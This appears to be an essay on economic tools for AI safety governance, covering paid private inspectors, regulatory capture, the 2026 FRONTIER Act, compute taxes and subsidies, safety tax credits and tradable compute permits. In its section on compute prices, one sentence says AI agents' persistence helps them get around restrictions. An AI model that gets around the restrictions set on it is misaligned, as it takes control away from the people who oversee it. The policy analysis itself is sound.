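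Developers won't join a voluntary scheme if meeting its requirements costs more than the legal protection is worth to them, which limits how strict the requirements can be. For example, a developer that expects to pay $300 million in misuse claims won't join if certification and the required precautions would cost $400 million, even if they would prevent $1 billion in harm. The legal protection is also worth least for the largest disasters, because the developer couldn't pay those claims in full even without it.

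Weak inspection is therefore more harmful in Ball's version than in Clark and Hadfield's. If a lenient private body certified this developer for $50 million, the developer would save $250 million and victims would lose their right to sue. In a compulsory scheme without legal protection, a lenient inspector would add little safety, but victims could still go to court. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and would have the government oversee the private bodies, but a developer that found the safeguards too demanding could leave the scheme.

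### How to pay inspectors

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a mathematical model to study when inspectors would invest in doing their job well. In the model, two firms race to build an AI system while one inspector monitors them. The inspector first decides whether to be good or poor at detecting carelessness. The firms see this choice, and each then decides whether to take precautions.

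In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time at a safe pace, and precautions cost 1. A firm that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys its prize. If both firms are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 1 = 49. A careless firm with a careful rival expects 40% of 150, or 60. Both firms therefore skip precautions, and each expects only 30.

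A good inspector catches a careless firm 60% of the time and makes it slow down to half the safe pace. That leaves the firm with a one-in-three chance of beating a careful rival. Its expected payoff from carelessness falls from 60 to

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100/3 = 44,

which is less than the 49 it would get by being careful. If the inspector caught only 40% of careless firms, the figure would be about 49.3, and carelessness would still pay.

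Being a good inspector costs 1 more than being a poor one, and a poor inspector catches nobody. The government could cover this cost by paying a bounty for each violation that an inspector finds. Or it could pay every inspector in advance and take the money back from any that misses a violation. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table shows what an inspector earns when either payment is 1.2.

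| What firms do | Bounty: good inspector | Bounty: poor inspector | Vigilant: good inspector | Vigilant: poor inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take care | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take care | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take care only if the inspector is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because firms in this example take care only when they expect violations to be caught. Under a bounty, an inspector that invests in better detection deters violations and then has none to report. It loses 1, so it stops investing, and the firms become careless again. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 2, a good inspector would make money from firms that never took care, but it would still lose 1 once firms responded to its presence. Bova and colleagues add that bounties would tempt inspectors to exaggerate or invent violations.

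The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence, so a good inspector earns money even when it finds nothing. This makes being good more profitable as long as

payment > extra cost of good inspection / (1 − *d*²),

where *d* is the chance that a poor inspector catches a careless firm. The chance is squared because an inspector with two careless customers has to catch both to keep its payment. If a poor inspector catches nobody, the payment must exceed 1. If it catches half of careless firms, the payment must exceed about 1.33.

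Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 inspectors and 50 firms that tend to copy their highest-earning peers. With bounties, almost no inspectors invested in good detection, and firms behaved as if there were no inspectors. With vigilant incentives, many inspectors invested and carelessness became much less common, but it didn't disappear. Once firms take care out of habit, a poor inspector earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2 (first row of the table), so inspectors invest less and some firms become careless again.

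The result depends on the government finding out whenever an inspector has missed something, as it always does in the model. If the government discovered only half of the misses by poor inspectors that catch nobody, the payment would have to exceed 2, because those inspectors would keep their money half the time. Firms must also be able to tell good inspectors from poor ones, and the good ones must catch enough unsafe firms. Paying more is not always better in the model, because very generous payments lead inspectors to slow firms down where the risk is small.

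Bova and colleagues conclude that a regulatory market strikes a better balance than government inspectors with the same detection rate. The government inspectors deter carelessness more thoroughly, but they slow firms down even when, by the model's measure, speed is worth the risk. That measure initially includes only the firms' own gains and losses. If skipping precautions made a firm four times as fast, a 50% chance of disaster would count as worth taking. Once Bova and colleagues include large harms to outsiders, too much regulation is no longer an important concern. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer private inspectors where the danger is a public catastrophe.

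### Whether developers would choose lenient inspectors

This model leaves out the main objection to regulatory markets, because its firms cannot choose their inspector. AI Frontiers argues that when developers choose and pay the organizations that certify them, those organizations have a financial reason to lower their standards. Bova and colleagues expect the same, and say firms would probably pay more to inspectors they thought would judge them favourably. In their example, a good inspector earns only 0.2 more than a poor one, while a firm with a careful rival gains 11 by skipping precautions undetected. If the two scales are comparable, a small part of the firm's gain could cancel the good inspector's advantage.

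Credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, are the best-known case. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for these grades. In the 1930s the US government began to rely on the grades, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds with low ones. In the 1970s the agencies started charging the borrowers whose bonds they graded instead, and those borrowers needed good grades to sell their bonds to many banks and pension funds.

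The credit rating agencies gave Orange County in California their highest grade a few months before it went bankrupt in 1994, and they rated the energy company Enron highly until its bankruptcy in 2001. In the financial crisis of 2008, they abruptly cut whole classes of mortgage investments from the top grade to junk. A congressional inquiry put much of the blame for the crisis on them.

Clark and Hadfield blame poor oversight more than the fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved rating agencies without supervising them and shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. When Congress gave the commission more power in 2006, the law still barred it from regulating how agencies arrived at their ratings. They also blame a lack of competition, because two agencies dominated the market. But a study they cite suggests that competition can make ratings worse. After errors damaged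 its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Borrowers want high grades more than accurate ones, so agencies competing for their business have reason to be generous. Competition therefore improves inspection only if someone other than the customer checks its quality.

Having no independent inspectors can be even worse. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing select and manage the employees who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, journalists reported that managers had discouraged staff from raising safety problems. The agency supervised certification work loosely throughout the industry. A 2015 government review described one official who oversaw nearly 400 manufacturing staff doing this work and had checked the work of only nine in a year. An agency that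 supervised AI inspectors this loosely would probably not notice which ones were lenient.

Two other precedents are more encouraging, though neither proves that the idea works. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of companies that make medical devices. The companies pay the auditors, and officials attend some audits to check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which shows that companies find the system convenient but not that it catches dangerous devices. Clark and Hadfield think that involving several governments makes capture less likely, since an auditor that won over one of them would still face the others.

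In England and Wales, a public board oversees nine regulators of lawyers. New kinds of legal business soon won about a third of the market, but the regulators have changed little. A lawyer would often have to retrain to move from one regulator to another, so the regulators have little need to compete and little reason to improve. Credit rating agencies have the opposite problem, because their customers can switch freely and the agencies therefore have a reason to please them. Private safety inspectors could face either problem, depending on how easily their customers can switch.

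This problem is harder in frontier AI because inspectors have so few potential customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among inspectors may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. An inspector of drones could survive losing one manufacturer out of a hundred, but an inspector of frontier models might have only one or two customers and could go out of business if it lost one.

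### Making leniency unprofitable

Licence loss is Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard. Suppose an inspector has two customers that each pay it $20 million a year, and one threatens to leave unless the inspector approves an unsafe model. Refusing would leave the inspector with $20 million a year, while approving would leave it with $40 million, or nothing if the government found out and revoked its licence. Approving the model therefore pays unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the inspector had ten customers paying the same amount, any chance above 10% would be enough to deter it, because it would have far more business to lose.

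The threat to revoke an inspector's licence must also be believable. If one inspector checked most frontier developers, revoking its licence would leave those developers without an inspector. Similarly, credit-rating agencies were hard to punish because so many financial rules depended on their ratings. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each inspector's share of the market.

**Putting the inspector's own money at stake** means a smaller chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the inspector with two customers also had to leave a $100 million deposit with the government, and would forfeit it for approving an unsafe model, a chance above about 14% would be enough. This resembles the vigilant incentive, except that the inspector supplies the money. But many organizations that now test frontier models are small nonprofits that could not afford such a deposit. Bova and colleagues also warn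 that few companies may want to enter a business in which one missed violation could ruin them.

Under random assignment, the government would pick each developer's inspector by lottery from a list of licensed ones, and perhaps pick again every few years. Inspectors could then no longer attract customers by being lenient. But developers also could not reward an inspector for working faster or more cheaply, which is the competition that Clark and Hadfield want. The government could restore some of that competition by giving more work to inspectors whose findings held up when someone else repeated their tests.

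**Pooled fees** would break the financial link between a developer and its inspector. Developers would pay into a common fund according to their size, and the government would pay the inspectors from it. This does little if developers still choose their inspectors, because a lenient inspector attracts more developers and collects more from the fund. Random assignment without pooled fees is also incomplete, because a developer could still offer its inspector a generous price. Together, the two measures would remove the most direct rewards for leniency. Developers could still offer an inspector's staff well-paid jobs, and Bova and colleagues note that the people qualified to inspect AI companies are often also qualified to work for them.

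### Laws and commitments in 2026

The new American proposals mostly let developers choose their licensed inspector, called an independent verification organization (IVO). The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. AI Frontiers describes two state measures. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, much as Ball proposes. Connecticut has enacted a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs.

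| Measure | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, safety assessment by an IVO | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Recommended corrections and a report to the Commerce Department, which can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | The developer | The developer | Publication of a summary and an edited version of the report |
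| California SB 813 (failed) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | No protection from lawsuits |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | No certificate to help the developer in court |

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It would have to report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a yearly audit that checks only whether they follow their own published safety plans.

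The bill bars developers from tying payment for the yearly audit to its result. Its section on IVOs has no such ban, although the Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. A ban would not remove an inspector's incentive to please the developer, because an inspector on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again.

After a bad IVO report, the developer would have 14 days to describe the corrections it had made or planned. The IVO would then have a week to judge whether they were adequate, and the developer would have to pass that judgment on to the government. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

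The consequences are weaker for less urgent problems. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports. It doesn't directly fine a developer that responds on time but rejects the recommended correction. The Commerce Department would decide when corrections become compulsory. A year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, less than 3% of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025.

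The rules for losing a licence are stronger, and they resemble a vigilant incentive. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO that discovered its earlier approval was wrong would have to report this within seven days, which could help it keep its licence. The government could also order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, which would make leniency riskier for the IVO.

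But the bill, like the credit-rating system, limits inspectors' liability. People could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by its deliberate misconduct. A business that lost $1 billion could not sue. This protection might encourage more companies to become inspectors, but it leaves the government as almost the only body that can punish a careless one. The bill would at least require a yearly public review of whether the IVOs were competing and remained independent.

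The bill could also miss dangerous models. It covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lets the government raise this threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model. Ball similarly criticizes such thresholds, pointing out that many failed to cover the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier. Ball would instead regulate the largest companies as a whole, including their internal practices.

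Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, so a bad finding would carry no automatic legal penalty. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline, so some auditors may start work before they know the standards.

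### Whether inspection slows the race

Inspection can slow a race when developers gain speed by skipping precautions. In Bova and colleagues' example, careless firms work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, so a project that would take three years with precautions takes two without them. An inspector that deters carelessness therefore adds a year. But the prize for winning stays the same, so developers still have reason to go as fast as their inspectors allow. Inspectors that compete to cause less delay would help them go faster.

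Even so, a minimum standard can lead some developers to exceed it. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead. If inspectors enforced a minimum of 0.5 on both developers, the leader could raise its level to 0.7 and still win, as it could when developers had to pay for disasters they caused. If the two developers were equally capable, the winner would do no more than the minimum, because neither would have a lead to give up for extra safety.

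This also shows why a single lenient inspector matters. If the rival found one that let it operate at a safety level of 0.1, the leader could not exceed 0.3 without risking defeat, however strict its own inspector was. Developers would therefore have reason to complain about a competitor's lax inspector, and Hadfield and Clark expect inspectors to expose one another too. But both developers and inspectors would need a way to find out how the lax inspector worked.

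The FRONTIER Act would probably slow developers only a little, because its IVOs would not have to approve a model before release. A developer could put a model on sale and receive a critical report months later. The government could suspend the model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Inspectors could slow the race more directly by checking whether developers kept an agreement to hold back. Bova and colleagues suggest that private inspectors enforce voluntary safety agreements between companies, which would make the agreements more credible because cheats would be more likely to get caught. This would help most when the race is a stag hunt, in which each developer is willing to pause if it is sure the others have. An inspector with access to several laboratories could confirm that they had paused without revealing one company's secrets to another. Ball adds that an intermediary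 could let developers share safety information with less risk of breaking competition law. However, a developer would have little reason to trust a report that its rival was holding back if the rival had chosen and paid the inspector.

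## Taxes, subsidies and the price of computing power

A tax can make a developer pay for danger before anyone gets hurt. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that people do too much of an activity when some of its harm falls on others, and that a tax can correct this. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to that harm. If a factory's smoke does $1 million of damage a year, a yearly tax of that amount gives the owner a reason to install a $600,000 filter that removes the smoke. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys how governments might apply this and other kinds of tax to AI.

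### Setting the rate for a catastrophe

In the earlier liability example, a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, but it expects to pay only $5 billion in damages on average. A Pigouvian tax would charge it the full expected harm of $50 billion before release. The developer would then pay for the $20 billion precaution that eliminates the risk, because doing so would avoid the tax.

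To set this tax, the government would have to know that the risk was 1%. The right tax would be $5 billion if the risk were 0.1%, and $500 billion, which is everything the developer owns, if it were 10%. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative, and Weil prefers liability to taxes for a similar reason.

The rate doesn't have to be exact. A tax of $25 billion, half the expected harm, would still make the $20 billion precaution worthwhile. But the tax must fall when the developer becomes safer, so the government, like private inspectors, needs a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

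Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before. If no precaution were available and the developer expected to earn $100 billion from the model, it would pay the $50 billion tax and release the model. In Pigou's theory this is the right outcome, because the gain is larger than the expected harm. This outcome is harder to accept when the harm would be irreversible and the tax revenue could not compensate the victims.

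### What governments can measure

Because danger is hard to measure, most proposals tax something easier to count, such as compute, or reward developers for spending on safety. If the developer takes the $20 billion precaution, it owes $50 billion less under a tax on risk. Under a tax on compute, it owes the same amount, or more if the precaution uses compute, as OpenAI's new monitoring does. A 25% tax credit for safety spending would give the developer $5 billion, but the developer would still have to spend $15 billion to reduce its own expected loss by $5 billion. The credit would have to exceed 75% to change the developer's decision.

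Faivre and Cen compare several things that a government could tax instead of danger.

| What the government taxes | What the tax covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of a model | Customers' use | Training, and models that a company runs for itself |
| Purchases of computing time | Training and use on rented machines | Companies that own their data centers |
| Electricity and water at data centers | Everything that runs there | The difference between AI and other computing |
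| Profits above a normal level | The companies that gain most from AI | How dangerous their models are |

The company that pays the tax may pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices. Higher prices reduce use, which can help when the harm comes from how much people use AI, but helps less when the danger comes from building a model. If a data center spreads an electricity tax across all its customers, a hospital that stores medical scans there pays part of the charge for a risky training run. Faivre and Cen add that the cost could fall on smaller companies and poorer users.

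Companies would also adapt to the definitions in the law. A tax on models above a certain size would encourage developers to stay just below that size, and a tax on AI companies would encourage them to split into separate businesses. A tax on all training would discourage companies from adapting an AI model to their own needs, which can include adding the safety training that clients supply in Tsoy's model. Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' marketing to decide who pays. A firm that advertises an AI product would owe tax on all its data-center activity, which would discourage firms from exaggerating how much AI they use.

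A tax could pay for oversight even if it did not change developers' behavior. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, up to $10 million. A 0.1% levy on the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025 would raise $13 million. Governments could use the money to hire the technical experts they would need to supervise private inspectors. Fees on tobacco manufacturers already help pay for federal tobacco regulation.

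### When expensive compute makes AI safer

Developers use compute both to make models more capable and to make them safer, so a tax on compute discourages both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model which effect is stronger. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × *Xp*^β

*s* = *A* × *Xs*^α × *p*^(−θ)

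*Xp* and *Xs* are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. θ is the safety-performance trade-off. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

Safety here means the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance that it doesn't. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

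If the developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α / β.

This follows from substituting the first formula into the second, which makes safety proportional to *Xs*^α × *Xp*^(−θβ). Multiplying both amounts of compute by *c* therefore multiplies safety by *c*^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Doubling all compute then multiplies safety by about 0.84 if θ is 1.5, and by about 1.19 if θ is 0.5.

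For a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, doubling its compute would lower that chance to 77% when θ is 1.5 and raise it to 83% when θ is 0.5. A tax that made the developer halve its compute would raise the chance to 83% in the first case and lower it to 77% in the second.

This calculation assumes that developers keep dividing their compute in the same way, but in the full model they can change the division. With θ at 1.5, a developer that doubled its performance compute would need about 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay equally safe. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model with algebra, so they used a computer to find the developers' best choices for many combinations of values. The condition held in every test, which is good evidence but not a proof.

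Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. It may be low for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast but dangerous one, and high for AI agents, whose growing persistence helps them both finish tasks and get around restrictions. Whether a compute tax helps also depends on how much compute contributes to safety research. If safety depends mostly on people's ideas, α might be only 0.1. With β still at 0.5, the threshold for θ would fall to 0.2, and a compute tax would be much more likely to help. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have far less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

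A tax also leaves the total amount of compute uncertain, whereas a system of tradable permits would cap it and let the price adjust.

### Why a small subsidy can make the race more dangerous

Governments and cloud companies can also charge developers different prices for compute. Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's cloud partnership with OpenAI as an example. In their model, making compute cheap enough for only one developer can bring the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely unless θ is low.

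The formulas show how this can happen. Suppose two identical developers each divide their compute equally between performance and safety, with θ at 1.5 and an 80% chance that each avoids causing a disaster. If a subsidy lets one of them double its compute and it keeps the same division, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59%, but its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 77%. The rival could still win, so the subsidized developer has reason to keep spending on performance. The rival may also cut its own precautions to catch up.

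If the subsidy gave the developer 100 times its original compute, the developer could use ten times as much as before for performance and 190 times as much for safety. It would then have a 76% chance of winning against an unchanged rival, and its chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 91%. With an even larger subsidy, the rival could hardly compete, and the developer could devote most of its compute to safety.

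This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If developers also want to build better AI as soon as possible for its own sake, a developer without serious rivals might still spend its subsidy on speed. A government would also have to choose a winner and accept less competition, although UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that competition can push firms toward speed.

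When one developer is better at improving performance, the safest recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on θ. If θ is fairly high, helping the stronger developer tends to be safer, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because a wider gap would make the weaker developer cut corners. If θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safest in Jensen and colleagues' example.

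Subsidizing the more cautious developer can also backfire. Suppose one developer thinks a disaster would be much worse than its rival does. Subsidizing that developer puts pressure on the rival, which responds by cutting safety. Subsidizing the rival instead relieves that pressure, and the cautious developer keeps most of its precautions even as it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing the less cautious developer was safer under many of the assumptions they tested. The case for subsidizing the cautious developer is stronger when its rival believes safety is extremely easy to achieve, at least if only the winner can cause a disaster.

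### Punishing careless developers and rewarding careful ones

Cheap compute helps a developer whether or not it takes care, but other incentives could depend on how developers behave. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies such incentives in the kind of two-developer race that Bova and colleagues used to study inspectors. A careless developer is again 1.5 times as fast but risks losing its winnings, and developers tend to copy whichever approach earns the most.

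| Chance of disaster if careless | What is best for the developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

The 33% comes from comparing two careless developers with two careful ones. The careless pair works 1.5 times as fast, which makes up for losing the prize up to a third of the time. But a careless developer with a careful rival wins the whole prize instead of half, so it still gains from being careless when the risk is much higher.

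The developers in this model punish and reward one another without a government. A careful developer can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can also help a careful rival go faster by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the careful developer itself somewhat.

Between 33% and 78%, where developers need an incentive to be careful, punishment usually reduces carelessness more than rewards do. It can work even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. Rewards do better only when the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains much more. Developers that give rewards tend to disappear from the model because others accept their help without giving any back, but while they last, they help careful developers replace careless ones.

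When the risk is below 33%, punishment can suppress useful innovation. If punishing a rival costs little and slows it down a lot, developers become careful even though they would all gain more by going faster. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

However, like Bova and colleagues' first comparison of inspectors, this advice is based only on the developers' own gains and losses. Suppose a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize. By the same arithmetic, carelessness would then benefit society only if the risk were below about 3%, rather than 33%, so over-punishment would be a much smaller worry.

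A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), offers a way to avoid over-punishing without knowing the risk. In its model, developers choose whether to promise to take precautions, and only those that break the promise face punishment, from either their rival or an outside institution. Developers that refuse to promise can go as fast as they like, but many careful developers will then stop taking precautions when competing against them. In the model, this arrangement preserves speed where the risk is low and produces more care where it is intermediate than punishment alone does. A government could copy it by offering tax benefits to developers that sign a safety agreement and fining those that break it, though someone would still have to detect violations.

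People may also respond to incentives less than these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model to explain the choices in their race experiment. The model fitted best when they assumed players responded only weakly to differences in what each strategy earned.

### A tax credit for safety research

Political opposition to slowing AI is one reason to prefer rewarding safety work. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) argues that American politicians see most safety rules as a handicap in a race with China, whereas a tax credit could make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. The paper estimates that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making AI more powerful as they do on safety.

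Their plan includes a tax credit for developers' safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The government would spend the recovered money on public safety work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), also proposed tax surcharges that rise in stages for AI that endangers the public.

Taking back tax benefits, which tax lawyers call recapture, gives developers something to lose. If a developer had claimed $250 million in safety credits and then released an unsafe model, it might have to repay all of them. But this penalty is small for a model with $50 billion in expected harm, and a developer that had never claimed the credit would have nothing to repay. Recapturing ordinary research tax breaks as well would increase the penalty. Either way, someone would have to decide that a model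 was unsafe, preferably before it caused a disaster that left the developer bankrupt and unable to repay.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a more detailed credit. Its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (Haykel, 2025) recommends a 25% credit on top of existing research incentives. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

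In Haykel's example, a developer spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit. The value of that benefit is unclear. A true credit would cut the developer's tax bill by $10 million, but Haykel describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal corporate rate, that would save only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the cost of the research.

The credit could also cost far more than the extra research it produces. If the developer spent $39 million the year before, it would need to spend only $1 million more to claim the credit on all $40 million. Taxpayers would then pay up to $10 million for at most $1 million in new safety research. A credit on the increase alone would be cheaper, but it would give developers less reason to maintain a large safety budget once they had one.

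### Whether ordinary product work would qualify

A developer could also earn the credit by relabelling work it already does. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on making its chatbot follow instructions more reliably, because customers pay for reliability. If it describes $400 million of this as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, it can claim $100 million without changing what it does. The rule that spending must rise each year would not prevent this, because the developer could relabel a little more of its budget every year.

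The description could be accurate, because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Haykel's list of qualifying research includes data privacy, robustness and ways for people to work with AI, all of which also improve ordinary products. The existing US research credit covers work that improves a product's function, performance, reliability or quality, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* explains. A tax inspector used to applying that test would have little reason to reject the chatbot claim. The safety credit would then mostly reward work that customers already pay for, and would do little for people who aren't customers.

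Eyal-Cohen and Arbel know about this problem. In the abstract of their draft, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), they criticize developers for "safety-washing," or making a show of safety without doing much about it. In the draft, they suggest that the tax agency could use its experience with research claims, require detailed records and compare results with industry benchmarks. Records can show what a developer's staff did, but not whether they would have done it anyway. Benchmarks, like Arbel's safety leaderboard, could reward general ability.

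A narrower credit would be harder to exploit, but it would support less of a developer's safety work. It could cover only work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could also pay only after independent researchers had repeated the results. Haykel's publication rule would help them, but developers could withhold details for security reasons, and the most important safety research may be the most sensitive.

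Even a tax credit claimed only for real safety work would add to a small budget. If a developer spends 100 times as much on capability as on safety, a credit that doubled its safety budget would still leave a ratio of 50 to 1. The extra spending could matter a great deal if a few neglected precautions prevent most of the danger, but it would not remove the incentive to race.

### Taxes and credits in force in 2026

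American tax law already gives AI developers large benefits for research, whether or not the research makes AI safer. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, a law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. They can also claim a credit of up to 20% of qualifying research costs above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. Compute Law Blog's *How AI companies deduct the cost of training compute* explains that the immediate deduction covers cloud computing for research, and that companies can write off the full cost of new AI servers at once.

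These rules effectively make compute cheaper. A profitable developer that spends $1 billion on computing for research can take $210 million off its federal tax bill in the same year. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute for everyone makes the race more dangerous if θ is above α/β. OpenAI wants the research credit to cover computing capacity that it reserves in other companies' data centers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. That would lower the effective price of compute further. Congress could instead give a larger credit for safety work than for other research, but it would then have to prevent developers from relabelling other research as safety work.

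In June 2026, Virginia approved the first statewide US tax specifically on data centers' electricity use, but kept a data center tax break worth about a billion dollars (Taylor, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, 2026). The tax is capped, so once a tax bill reaches the limit, using more electricity doesn't increase it (Aton, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, 2026). By October, the revenue was arriving slowly (Scott, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, 2026).

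Virginia's tax on data center electricity doesn't depend on how safely a developer behaves, so it mainly raises money. The revenue helps lower health insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, points out that this could give the state an interest in having more data centers built. If a government came to depend on revenue from a tax meant to slow risky AI development, it could likewise have an interest in that development continuing.

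While legislators are writing a tax, AI companies could also weaken it by lobbying for exemptions that protect them and shift the cost to smaller competitors. Faivre and Cen point out that these companies have money and expertise, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered and poorly organized. Research on other industries links corporate lobbying to lower tax rates. Developers could also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

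Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to create a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centers' energy use. These proposals mostly aim to share the gains from AI or pay for its side effects. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects to any tax policy designed to slow the adoption of AI, and blames slow adoption of software for part of Japan's economic stagnation since 1990. This argument is stronger against taxing everyday use of AI than against taxing the few training runs that might be dangerous.

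A tax or credit can be easier to pass than most other AI laws because Congress can make major tax changes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation designed its safety credit for a 2025 bill that would use this procedure, but the law Congress passed that July made AI research cheaper without singling out safety.

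## Tradable permits for large training runs

A compute tax fixes the price and lets developers decide how much to use. Under cap and trade, the government instead fixes the total amount of compute, issues permits that add up to it, and lets companies trade them at whatever price they agree on.

The idea comes from pollution control. Suppose a steel mill and a paper mill each emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and the government gives each of them permits for 80 tons. The steel mill can cut its emissions for $20 a ton and the paper mill for $60. If each cut 20 tons, the total cost would be $1,600. But the steel mill can cut 40 tons for $800 and sell its 20 spare permits to the paper mill for $40 each. Emissions still fall to 160 tons, at half the cost, and each mill ends up $400 better off than without the trade.

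Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market for the compute used in the largest AI training runs, similar to the carbon market the European Union opened in 2005. Christoph chose compute because it is easy to count. Cloud companies already track its use by the chip-hour, whereas people can disagree about how capable or dangerous a model is.

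### Permits weighted by risk

In Christoph's plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of capability. It would cap the total compute for those runs in a given period, and developers would need permits for each unit they used. Independent evaluations would give each developer a risk weight, which would multiply the number of permits it needs. Stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would reduce the weight. Auditors would check developers at random, and penalties would escalate.

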